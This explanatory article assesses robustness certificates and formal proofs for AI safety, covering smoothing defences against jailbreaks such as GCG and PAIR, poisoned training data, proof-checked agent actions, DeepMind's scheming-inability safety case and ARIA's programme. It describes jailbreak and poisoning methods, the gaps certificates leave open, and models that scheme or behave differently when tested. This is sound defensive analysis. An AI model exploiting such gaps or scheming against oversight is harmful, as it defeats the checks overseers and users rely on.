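Chen and colleagues used a version of randomized smoothing to certify detectors. The simplest variant makes many copies of the input, hides each token in a copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores across the copies. If an attacker changes d tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability β^d, and the attack has no effect on that copy. The average score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d. If β is 0.8, the average score is 0.99 and the detector flags anything above 0.5, then three changed tokens can lower the score to 0.502 at worst, and four can lower it to 0.40, so the certified radius is three tokens. To average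 0.99, the detector has to recognize harmful requests from about a fifth of their tokens.

With a related variant that swaps in random tokens, a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached 6.41 tokens, but that radius applies only to attackers who change a region after the request. A radius of two tokens around a 20-token request covers about 475 billion variants. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and none rewords the whole request. The certificate also gives no protection against a harmful request that the detector missed before any tokens were changed.

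In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) certify that a model's answer to a classification question or a maths problem stays the same when an attacker replaces a few words. They create 1,000 variants of each input by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, run ChatGPT-3.5 on them and take a vote among the answers. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, 3.51 for sorting news articles by topic and 1.16 for maths problems.

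These figures allow an error rate of 5%, fifty times the usual 0.1% for images. The method first reduces the input to its most important words, and the radius applies to this shortened text. An attacker can change the original text, which may alter the selection of words. The proof also assumes that the replacement for a word does not depend on that word, which is hard to reconcile with looking up synonyms.

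The most serious problem is the value used for γ, the worst-case probability that an attacker's change alters the model's answer when a variant keeps a changed word. The safe value is 1, but Wang and colleagues use the share of variants that received the winning answer, which they justify by assuming that two events are roughly independent. Suppose each variant keeps 5 of 20 words and 92% of variants receive the winning one of two labels. If an attacker changes two words, a variant has a 45% chance of keeping at least one of them. With γ = 1, the winning label's share could fall to 47%, so two changes are not certified. With γ = 0.92, the calculated minimum is 51%, so they are. Independence is a poor assumption because an attacker will pick the words that matter most to the answer.

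*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims a "deterministic certificate of safety" for Llama-3. The guarantee holds only up to a limited number of changed tokens, so it certifies stability under those changes rather than safety in general. In the paper's tests, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. If the certificates are valid, the remaining successful attacks must have changed more tokens than the certificate covers or used prompts that had no certificate.

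### A certificate fitted to known attacks

SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks that add a computed string of characters to a harmful request. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are jailbreaks, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. The original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed, and always works otherwise. Under this assumption, simple counting gives the chance that the defence succeeds.

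*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, and found that it fails. As more characters were changed, the success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially and then levelled off above zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters are changed, and estimates k and ε from measured attacks.

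In their worked example, an organization wants a 95% chance of stopping GCG, an attack whose added strings are often nonsensical, on Llama 2:

1. The organization accepts an ε of 5%.
2. The measured success rate after k changes is about 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which first falls below 5% at k = 6.
3. The prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100. Each copy changes 24 characters at random, and at least six of them fall in the added string about 98% of the time.
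4. Each copy is therefore safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.
5. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough.

The formula gives ten copies a failure rate of about one in 50,000, which is far better than the target. But it requires a limit on the success rate of each individual attack, and the measurements give only an average over many attacks. Suppose that 5% of the added strings survive any change and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average is 5%, but the defence fails against one attack in twenty, no matter how many copies it makes.

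If the premise is true, the certificate rules out failure through an unlucky draw of random changes, but it doesn't cover attacks that violate the premise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR, which uses a language model to rephrase the request persuasively, withstands changed characters better than GCG because its effect depends on the prompt's meaning. They say users must refit the numbers for each combination of model and attack. If an attack's success rate levels off above 5%, no value of k meets the organization's requirement. Against an attack that succeeds on 60% of copies, the defence works 37% of the time with ten copies and only 3% of the time with 100, because the vote amplifies whatever most copies do. The organization's certificate would not show this, since its numbers come from the old attack.

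The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The original SmoothLLM experiments included one adaptive attack, which did no better than ordinary ones, but one failure is weak evidence that other adaptive attacks would fail. Unlike certificates for images, this one does not end the cycle of new attacks and new defences.

Security proofs also rely on assumptions, but usually simpler ones, such as the hardness of factoring. This certificate assumes that attacks rarely work after six characters are changed, which is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. "Estimated protection against GCG" would be a more accurate name than "certificate". The defence may still be worth using, since it needs only ten or twenty runs of the model, compared with the thousands needed for smoothed images. But it lowers the quality of answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters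 changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Longer conversations

An attacker can also work gradually over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a guarantee for one turn (a message and its reply) carries over to many. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability that every turn is safe falls to about 0.60 over ten turns and 0.08 over fifty. The paper proves that no better bound holds in general.

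To improve on this, they assume that from any safe point in a conversation, the next turn is safe and keeps most of the safety margin with probability at least β. Ten turns are then safe with probability at least β^10. They present this as an improvement when β exceeds the worst-case probability that a single turn is safe, but by their own definitions it cannot, because any turn that is safe and keeps its margin is also a safe turn. In the experiments they estimate β by sampling, and the estimate can exceed the worst-case probability if the sample misses the worst cases.

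The formal guarantee covers only small character changes, five per message in the main tests. It does not cover attacks that gradually steer the conversation towards a harmful topic, although the experiments include such attacks. The experiments use refusal phrases and unsafe keywords to detect harm.

The same arithmetic applies to agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. For a 90% chance that all 1,000 steps of a task are safe, this method requires each step to fail less than about once in 9,500 times. If 100 out of 100 samples are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3%.

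### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also plant harmful examples in a model's training data. Ghitu and Wicker limit the damage by having many models vote. They divided 50,000 examples of how to use software tools into 500 sets and trained a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. A planted example affects only the copy trained on it, so an attacker who changes r examples can change at most r of the 500 votes.

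Suppose that 300 copies vote for tool A, 150 for tool B and 50 for a harmful tool C. Moving 76 votes from A to B changes the outcome, but making C win requires moving 126 votes from A to C. A certificate against one particular harmful output can therefore hold under more poisoning than a certificate against any change.

In the experiment, every valid tool call other than the one the vote had chosen counted as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. On one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel removes the delay but not the extra computation. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training, and the certificate also protects the vote's wrong choices.

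This is the most convincing certificate for a language model so far, because it holds however the attacker chooses the poisoned examples, and the harmful outputs form a definite list. But all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the original training data could affect every vote.

The results are weaker for harmful text. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, to prefer harmless answers, then asked whether an attacker could make an ensemble produce a particular unsafe response from a dataset. Against nine poisoned examples, they could rule out the response's first token in only 26% to 55% of cases. They could rule it out in over 90% of cases if the attacker had to succeed on many prompts at once. Neither certificate covers the same unsafe advice in different words. Ghitu and Wicker also name attacks through prompts and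 hidden triggers as open problems.

### Typos and formatting

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a model still answers correctly at least 90% of the time when its prompt varies at random through accidental changes, such as typos or a different layout. The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions where the first token of the reply is the answer.

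| Random change | Prompts certified, original models | Prompts certified, corrected models |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 8% to 9% | 17% to 56% |
| Typos and similar changes | 9% to 32% | 14% to 64% |

The correction counteracts the average shift that random changes cause in the model's output. It adds almost no computation when the model runs, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered prompts. The guarantee suits hazards without an attacker, such as typos or dust on the warehouse camera, provided real typos resemble the simulated ones. An attacker could choose one of the variants the model gets wrong.

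### Proofs about the software around the model

Developers can also leave the model uncertified and prove properties of the programs that handle its output. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) puts the language model on the untrusted side of a "trust boundary". On the other side, programs check the model's output and produce proofs that can be verified in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

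In this design, an agent only proposes actions, and a small program checks that each one meets stated conditions before it goes ahead. If the agent proposes deleting a file, for example, the program might check that the file is in a permitted folder. The proof shows that the program allows only actions that meet the conditions. It holds regardless of why the model proposed the action, so a jailbreak cannot undermine it.

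In a test on an isolated file system, this method blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's target of 95%, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. As with Zcash's missing equation, the method's proofs were valid but its conditions were incomplete, and they did not cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions.

Another part of the design splits an answer into claims and withholds the answer if reference documents contradict too much of it. On a standard question-answering dataset, it caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. Lean can verify that the program applied the rule correctly, but another AI model decides whether a document contradicts a claim, and Lean can't verify that the decision is right. Koomullil lists five assumptions of this kind that no proof can remove, including that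 the answer has been split correctly and that two phrasings mean the same thing.

### Risks without a certificate

Safety cases for the most capable models have to address dangerous assistance, such as help with a novel cyberattack, and unwanted actions by agents. The table lists the certificates that come closest to covering these risks.

| Risk | Closest certificate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
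| Dangerous help in answer to a reworded request | Chen and colleagues: a flagged request stays flagged after about 2 to 6 token changes | Rewording; requests the detector misses; the content of the answer |
| Dangerous help drawn out over a conversation | Liu and colleagues: a bound for small character changes in each message | Gradual persuasion; harm without the listed keywords |
| Unwanted actions by an agent | Koomullil: no action goes ahead unless it meets the stated conditions | Unsafe actions that meet the conditions |
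| Harmful behaviour planted in training | Ghitu and Wicker: a vote resists a limited number of poisoned examples | Earlier training data; hidden triggers; rewordings of the harmful output |

None of these certificates shows that a language model will refuse to give dangerous help, or that an agent will avoid harm in an open-ended task. A certified radius covers only near-copies of one prompt, whereas the claim that a model won't help with a cyberattack covers every possible prompt. Such a claim often also depends on the model's capabilities, and a proof that its answers are stable provides no evidence about those.

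Models that accept images and sound give attackers more options. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulate 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, 58 of which involve images or video. Distance is a more meaningful measure of change for images than for text, so a certificate could in principle limit how much a faint change affects the part of the model that processes images. But an attacker can also put written instructions in an image, which is too large a change in pixels for such a certificate to cover, and the model's answer is still text.

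Safety claims are easier to certify when a developer restricts what the model can do. If a warehouse used a language model only to choose one of three shelves for each parcel, the developer could list the few harmful outcomes, and a checking program could enforce a rule such as keeping flammable goods off the top shelf. The rule would work only if the hazard label was read correctly. If the model also wrote handling advice for drivers, nobody could list every dangerous sentence in advance.

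## Which steps lead from a certificate to a claim that a system is safe?

When a model only chooses which of three shelves a parcel goes on, a developer can list the harmful choices and prove something about them. But the proof covers only the program's inputs and outputs, so it supports a safety claim about where parcels end up only if several other premises also hold.

### The argument as a list of premises

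Suppose the warehouse company wants to claim that its sorting robot will never put flammable goods next to a heater. A camera photographs the hazard labels, and a classifier with a certified accuracy of 94% at a radius of 2/255 identifies them. The company needs every premise in the table to get from the certificates to the claim.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it | What the certificate adds |
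|---|---|---|
| The theorem behind the certificate is correct | Expert review or a computer-checked proof | Nothing |
| The verifier is sound | A separate program that checks its proofs | A proof to check, if the verifier writes one out |
| The robot runs the certified classifier | A comparison of the model files and the software around them | The exact model to compare against |
| New parcels resemble the test photographs | Fresh photographs from the warehouse | Nothing |
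| Dust and tampering stay within the radius | Measurements of dust; records of tampering | The limit to measure against |
| The certified reading is correct | Photographs that people have labelled | Nothing |
| A correct reading keeps flammable goods away from the heater | Trials of the whole robot | Nothing |
| Nothing else puts them there | A search for other hazards; accident records | Nothing |

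If the theorem is correct, the verifier is sound and the robot runs the certified classifier, then no change within the radius can alter a certified reading. The certificate supports only this step of the safety argument. Certified accuracy counts only correct readings, but it is measured on the test set, so it is informative about new parcels only if their photographs resemble the test photographs.

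The company can confirm that the robot runs the certified classifier by comparing a hash of the robot's model file with a hash of the certified one. A match shows that the parameters are the same, but the camera's software might still resize or compress pictures in a way the verifier did not consider. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models another company maintains and may update without notice. Such an update would end the guarantee without anyone in the warehouse knowing.

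If the company certifies each photograph as it arrives, it relies less on new parcels resembling old ones, but it still needs labelled photographs to estimate how often certified readings are correct.

Components that are each reliable or verified can still form an unreliable system if their assumptions or interfaces are incompatible, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically. For example, the classifier might correctly report "flammable" in a format that the robot's older control software reads as "fragile".

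Small doubts about many premises add up. If each of the eight premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40%, and it is 34% if the premises are independent. Removing all doubt about the theorem and the verifier lowers the upper figure only to 30%. (A false premise does not mean that an accident will happen, only that the argument no longer rules one out.)

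### A worked example with invented numbers

An online marketplace uses a detector to flag photographs of banned goods, and some sellers alter their photographs to avoid it. All the numbers in this example are invented. On photographs of banned goods, the detector has a certified accuracy of 70% at some radius.

Suppose that 40% of the altered photographs stay within this radius of the original. Among these, an attack can succeed only on the 30% of photographs without a certified correct answer. The certificates do not cover the other 60% of attacks, so the worst case is that all of them succeed:

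> 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 72%

If 95% of the altered photographs stay within the radius, the worst case is much better:

> 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 33.5%

The detector, the verifier and the certificates are the same in both cases. The only difference is that the marketplace has learned more about its sellers. The next table shows the worst-case success rate for other combinations.

| Attacks within the radius | Certified accuracy 70% | Certified accuracy 85% | Certified accuracy 100% |
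|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| 70% | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 5% |

If only 40% of attacks stay within the certified radius, up to 60% of attacks could succeed even with perfect certified accuracy. Certified accuracy matters much more once there is good evidence that nearly all attacks stay within the radius.

That evidence is hard to get. If the marketplace examines 100 past attempts and finds 95 within the radius, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true share was at least about 90%, which gives a worst case of 37%. But sellers will try larger changes once small ones stop working, so the share is likely to fall after the detector goes into use. Past measurements of dust are a more reliable guide to the future because dust doesn't adapt.

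The calculation also assumes that sellers' photographs are as likely to have a certificate as the test photographs are. A seller who can run the verifier can choose a photograph without a certificate. If every seller does this, the worst case is 100%, even if all changes stay within the radius.

The actual success rate of attacks may be far lower than any of these figures, because many photographs without a certificate are robust and many changes larger than the certified limit also fail. The marketplace can estimate the actual rate by testing known attacks, but then part of its argument rests on test results instead of proof.

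### Stated assumptions and defeaters

Writers of safety cases record an assumption next to the claim that depends on it. They also record defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. "Sellers may crop the photograph" is a defeater for the claim that altered photographs stay within the radius. The marketplace could answer it with data on cropping, limit the claim to uncropped photographs, or leave the defeater open so that whoever approves the system knows about the remaining doubt.

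A review of a real safety case shows what a search for defeaters can find. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to this argument, a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests on simpler tasks indicated that the model did not have both.

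*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They praised its clear structure, but found several gaps:

- **Undefined harm.** The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
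- **Unclear system.** It did not specify whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- **Unclear setting.** It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- **No expiry.** Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer is working to increase an ability whose absence the argument relies on. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observations would invalidate it.

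The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm without stealth and found two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but one good counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the premise.

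Google DeepMind's argument contains no robustness certificate, but it has a similar weak point. The tests measured what the model can do, and the reviewers objected most strongly to inferring from those results that the model would not cause harm. A more accurate test would not have answered that objection, just as a larger certified radius would not show that a correct reading keeps parcels away from the heater.

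Recording a doubt helps only if it can affect the decision. In an example from Tan (2026), *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, an AI model wrote a program that generated the shape of part of an aircraft wing. The result passed all 23 automatic checks, and a simulation then gave favourable stress values. Such simulations divide a part into small cells, and engineers trust the result only if using smaller cells barely changes it. The evidence for this was insufficient under rules fixed in advance, so the stress criteria did not pass automatically and went to an engineer for judgement.

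Some assumptions can be monitored while the system runs. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking monitors to individual claims in a safety case. Its example is a robot that inspects radiation levels in a nuclear store. If a sensor reading violated an assumption made during design, the software would mark the affected claim as "reopened" and attach the log. The paper implements only the design stage, not the monitoring. The warehouse could do the same by photographing a reference card every hour and reopening the claim about dust if any pixel value has moved by more than 2/255.

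### Estimates of confidence

Some researchers calculate confidence in the main claim from confidence in the evidence. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) split confidence in each statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against, belief is r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). For instance, 18 successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

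They also assign a confidence to each step of the argument. In their example, every step has a belief of 0.95. Even with complete confidence in the three pieces of evidence, belief in the main claim is only 0.86, because each step adds some doubt. When belief in the three pieces is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, belief in the main claim falls to 0.74. Doubt about an assumption attached to the main claim lowers confidence in that claim further.

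This method shows that a proof removes doubt from only one part of an argument. The warehouse company could assign a belief of 1 to the theorem and still have little confidence in its main claim. But many of the inputs are expert opinions, so a figure such as 0.95 for a step can look more precise than it is. Herd and colleagues report that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because they take more work and come with too little guidance.

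Two reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had a similar experience when they tried to weigh the evidence with a numerical method. Using it made them examine the evidence carefully, but they could not use the resulting numbers directly. Such calculations seem most useful for finding the premise that matters most, which in the marketplace example was the share of attacks within the radius.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

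Several pieces of evidence for the same claim should increase confidence in it only if they can fail separately. In the method by Herd and colleagues, combining two independent reports of 18 successful tests each lowers the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.05. If both reports describe the same 18 tests, the uncertainty should stay at 0.1. Herd and colleagues warn that evidence is often not independent in practice, for example when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model.

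Pieces of evidence for robustness are especially likely to share assumptions, so they can all mislead together. Suppose the marketplace presents similar certified accuracies from two verifiers and a test with the strongest known attacks. All three use the same photographs and assume that sellers stay within the radius. If each had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three mislead would be one in a thousand. If the 10% comes from their shared assumption about sellers, the chance that all three mislead is still 10%.

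The second verifier can reveal an error in the first. This supports the premise that the verifier is sound, but it provides no further evidence about sellers. A writer can avoid counting evidence twice by listing which premise each piece supports and which premises it relies on.

Agreement between AI models raises the same concern. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models in which the models' errors were substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. A company that asks three models whether a specification matches its requirements should therefore not treat their answers as three independent opinions.

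### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to bring far more of the argument inside the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call their approach guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers behind the panda picture. Their approach has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it.
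- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For the warehouse, the world model would describe the camera, the dust, the robot's movements and the position of the heater. The specification might require that the chance of flammable goods ending up within two metres of the heater is below one in a million per year. The proof would cover what the robot does with each reading and every other way the goods could end up near the heater that the model includes.

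The world model does not have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that it overestimate the possible effects where feasible. For example, if measured dust changes pixel values by up to 2/255, the model could allow changes of up to 4/255, and a proof would still apply to the real warehouse. But a very pessimistic model may allow so many accidents that no useful robot can meet the specification.

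Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing cannot provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, bridge engineers rely on models, tests and safety margins, and do not prove that a bridge cannot collapse. The comparison therefore supports quantitative modelling more than it supports proof.

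Guaranteed safe AI replaces several premises about the world with two large ones: that the world model leaves out nothing important, and that the specification captures what people mean by harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or definitions of harm that suit a particular setting.

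### Objections to the world model and the specification

The best-known objection, from Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that a developer who proves a system is safe in a world model still has to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would prefer that developers spend the time directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

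This fairly describes what the proof leaves open, but moving a problem can still be useful, because a written world model gives reviewers something definite to criticize. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had no such description and could not tell whether the claim covered the model's tools. Threat modelling is needed either way, because somebody has to decide what the world model should include.

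Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. The first point needs qualifying because Hu and colleagues certified image classifiers with 2 billion parameters, although they designed those networks for certification and the certificates cover only tiny changes to a picture. The second point is too strong for ordinary image classifiers, because Murray found that rounding errors rarely matter at 32-bit precision unless somebody has tampered with the network.

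The hardest cases involve biology and people. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach. A critic commenting on it asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

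Specifying harm is difficult even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to other computers. Its developer can prove that it does what they want, but it is much harder to prove that no harmless-looking series of requests will ever trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe every way that anything outside the program can fail.

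### How proponents reply

Dickson wrote that proponents hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British research programme described below, replied that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. The reply corrects a misreading of the proposal, but the probability still comes from the world model. If the model omits forklifts, a proven limit of one in a million does not account for the chance that a forklift pushes a parcel towards the heater.

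Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. He also argues that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models for materials, fluids and circuits. Another commenter objects that nobody could work out the details of how water freezes from those laws without experiments. Engineers' models are useful because people have tested them, so a proof that uses such a model also depends on those tests.

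A commenter asked Omohundro whether he meant that one could prove a brain-like system would always act safely. In reply, he described the narrower goal of securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. That means proving, for example, that software does not leak cryptographic keys to a defined class of attackers. This is much more realistic than proving that an AI model will never cause harm, but it protects against fewer risks because, as the commenter pointed out, a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

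A guarantee does not remove the need to monitor a system while it runs, because the guarantee applies only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring can show when it no longer is. Critics who see a contradiction in plans to do both therefore have a weak objection. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, considers monitoring an excellent idea but thinks it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

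### Cheap proofs

Omohundro also predicted that AI would soon make proofs fast and cheap, and for software this has happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines, which averages nearly 1.5 million per library.

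An AI model can write more proof text than anyone can read, but nobody has to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so the model has to try again. Omohundro wants to use the same check for AI systems that may be hostile. They would have to supply a proof with every design or action, and people would use only the designs and actions whose proofs pass.

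The proofs by Claude cover compiled code, the form in which a computer runs a program. A proof about the code that programmers write does not cover errors the compiler introduces, so the deployed system could still differ from the verified one. In the warehouse, similar proofs could cover the program that turns a label reading into a shelf number.

Making proofs easier to produce does much less to support the premises about the world. A valid proof may concern the wrong statement, as with Zcash's missing equation. Tan notes that a manager's approval of a specification records a decision but does not prove that the specification matches the actual requirement.

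The critics were right that proofs about complicated software used to be rare and expensive, but AI has removed much of that obstacle. Their objections about biology, psychology and unknown effects elsewhere still stand, because they concern what to prove.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the first-named author of the 2024 paper, started it in mid-2024. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could work with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids. Dalrymple hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

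The plan has changed considerably. The programme cancelled its work on training specialized AI models because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

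The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding, on subjects such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continues and includes work on medicine supply chains. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the new focus on cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better security. There is good evidence that verification works in this area. Ammann cites an American programme in which formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. But world models are easiest to build in cybersecurity, because a program's behaviour follows precise rules, so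 success there would not settle the dispute about modelling the physical world, still less the one about human psychology.

Ammann largely agrees with the critics about what a proof leaves open. As AI takes over the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine carefully. The programme is funding research on tools that reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann also notes that a regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

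### Which tests a certificate can replace

A sound, deterministic certificate makes it unnecessary to test further attacks within its radius for that input and that model. Even a small image has too many variants within the radius to test them all, and a billion random tests could miss one that an attacker would find by calculation.

Attacking some certified inputs is still worthwhile because it tests the premises behind the certificate. If an attack succeeds within the certified radius, the verifier or the arithmetic contains an error, or the deployed model doesn't match the certified one. A few thousand attempts take little effort, although failed attacks cannot prove that the premises hold. Testers should also attack inputs without a certificate to learn how many are fragile.

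The other premises need separate tests, and ordinary sampling works well for some of them. Tan gives a standard rule that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the warehouse company measures the dust in 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and never finds it above 2/255, it can conclude with the same confidence that the dust exceeds that level in fewer than about one picture in 1,000. The result holds only while conditions stay the same, so building work next door would be a reason to measure again.

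Sampling works less well against people who adapt. To test whether attackers stay within the radius, the marketplace should hire testers who may alter photographs however they like, and pay them for every banned product that gets past the detector. Testers who had to keep to the radius could not show whether attackers would go outside it.

Trials of the whole system can also expose premises that nobody wrote down. The warehouse company could load the robot with dummy parcels, dirty its lens and check where it puts them. It might find that the robot reads every label correctly but places tall parcels one shelf too far to the left, next to the heater.

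## How should regulators and AI companies weigh a certificate?

Cryptographers and aircraft engineers have long had to decide how much a proof should count toward approving a system. NIST, which runs public competitions to choose cryptographic standards, considers security proofs but does not require them. Aviation authorities let a proof replace certain tests if the developer meets strict conditions. AI regulators, who have barely begun to consider robustness certificates, can learn from both approaches.

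### NIST requires a list of attacks, not a proof

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, written for the competition that began in 2016, defined the attacks that a scheme had to withstand. Designers did not have to prove their scheme secure, but NIST would consider any proof they had. NIST noted that proofs generally rest on unproven assumptions. They can still rule out common kinds of attack, or link a new scheme to an older, better-studied problem.

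NIST kept this policy when it asked for additional signature schemes in 2022. Designers could leave out a proof but had to summarize the known attacks and estimate how much computation each would take (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*). NIST accepted 40 candidates and kept 14 after the first round. It weighed the designers' arguments, attacks by its own staff and outsiders, and the amount of good analysis of each scheme and of similar ones.

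In December 2025, NIST also asked cryptographers to look for errors in the candidates' specifications and security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Attacks in earlier competitions had helped NIST choose the winners and exposed design mistakes in schemes that it later standardized.

For example, NIST advanced the signature scheme HAWK to the third round in May 2026 because it was fast and needed only integer arithmetic. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST also asked for more analysis of HAWK's security assumptions. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) allowed about two years for the round. An AI-discovered attack defeated HAWK in July 2026.

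The first serious challenge to HAWK came within six weeks, but it was wrong. Four researchers argued that an attacker could recover the secret key in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with the help of AI models and found that one assumption appeared to fail. A successful attack came a month later, before NIST had standardized HAWK, so nobody had to replace it in products that followed a NIST standard.

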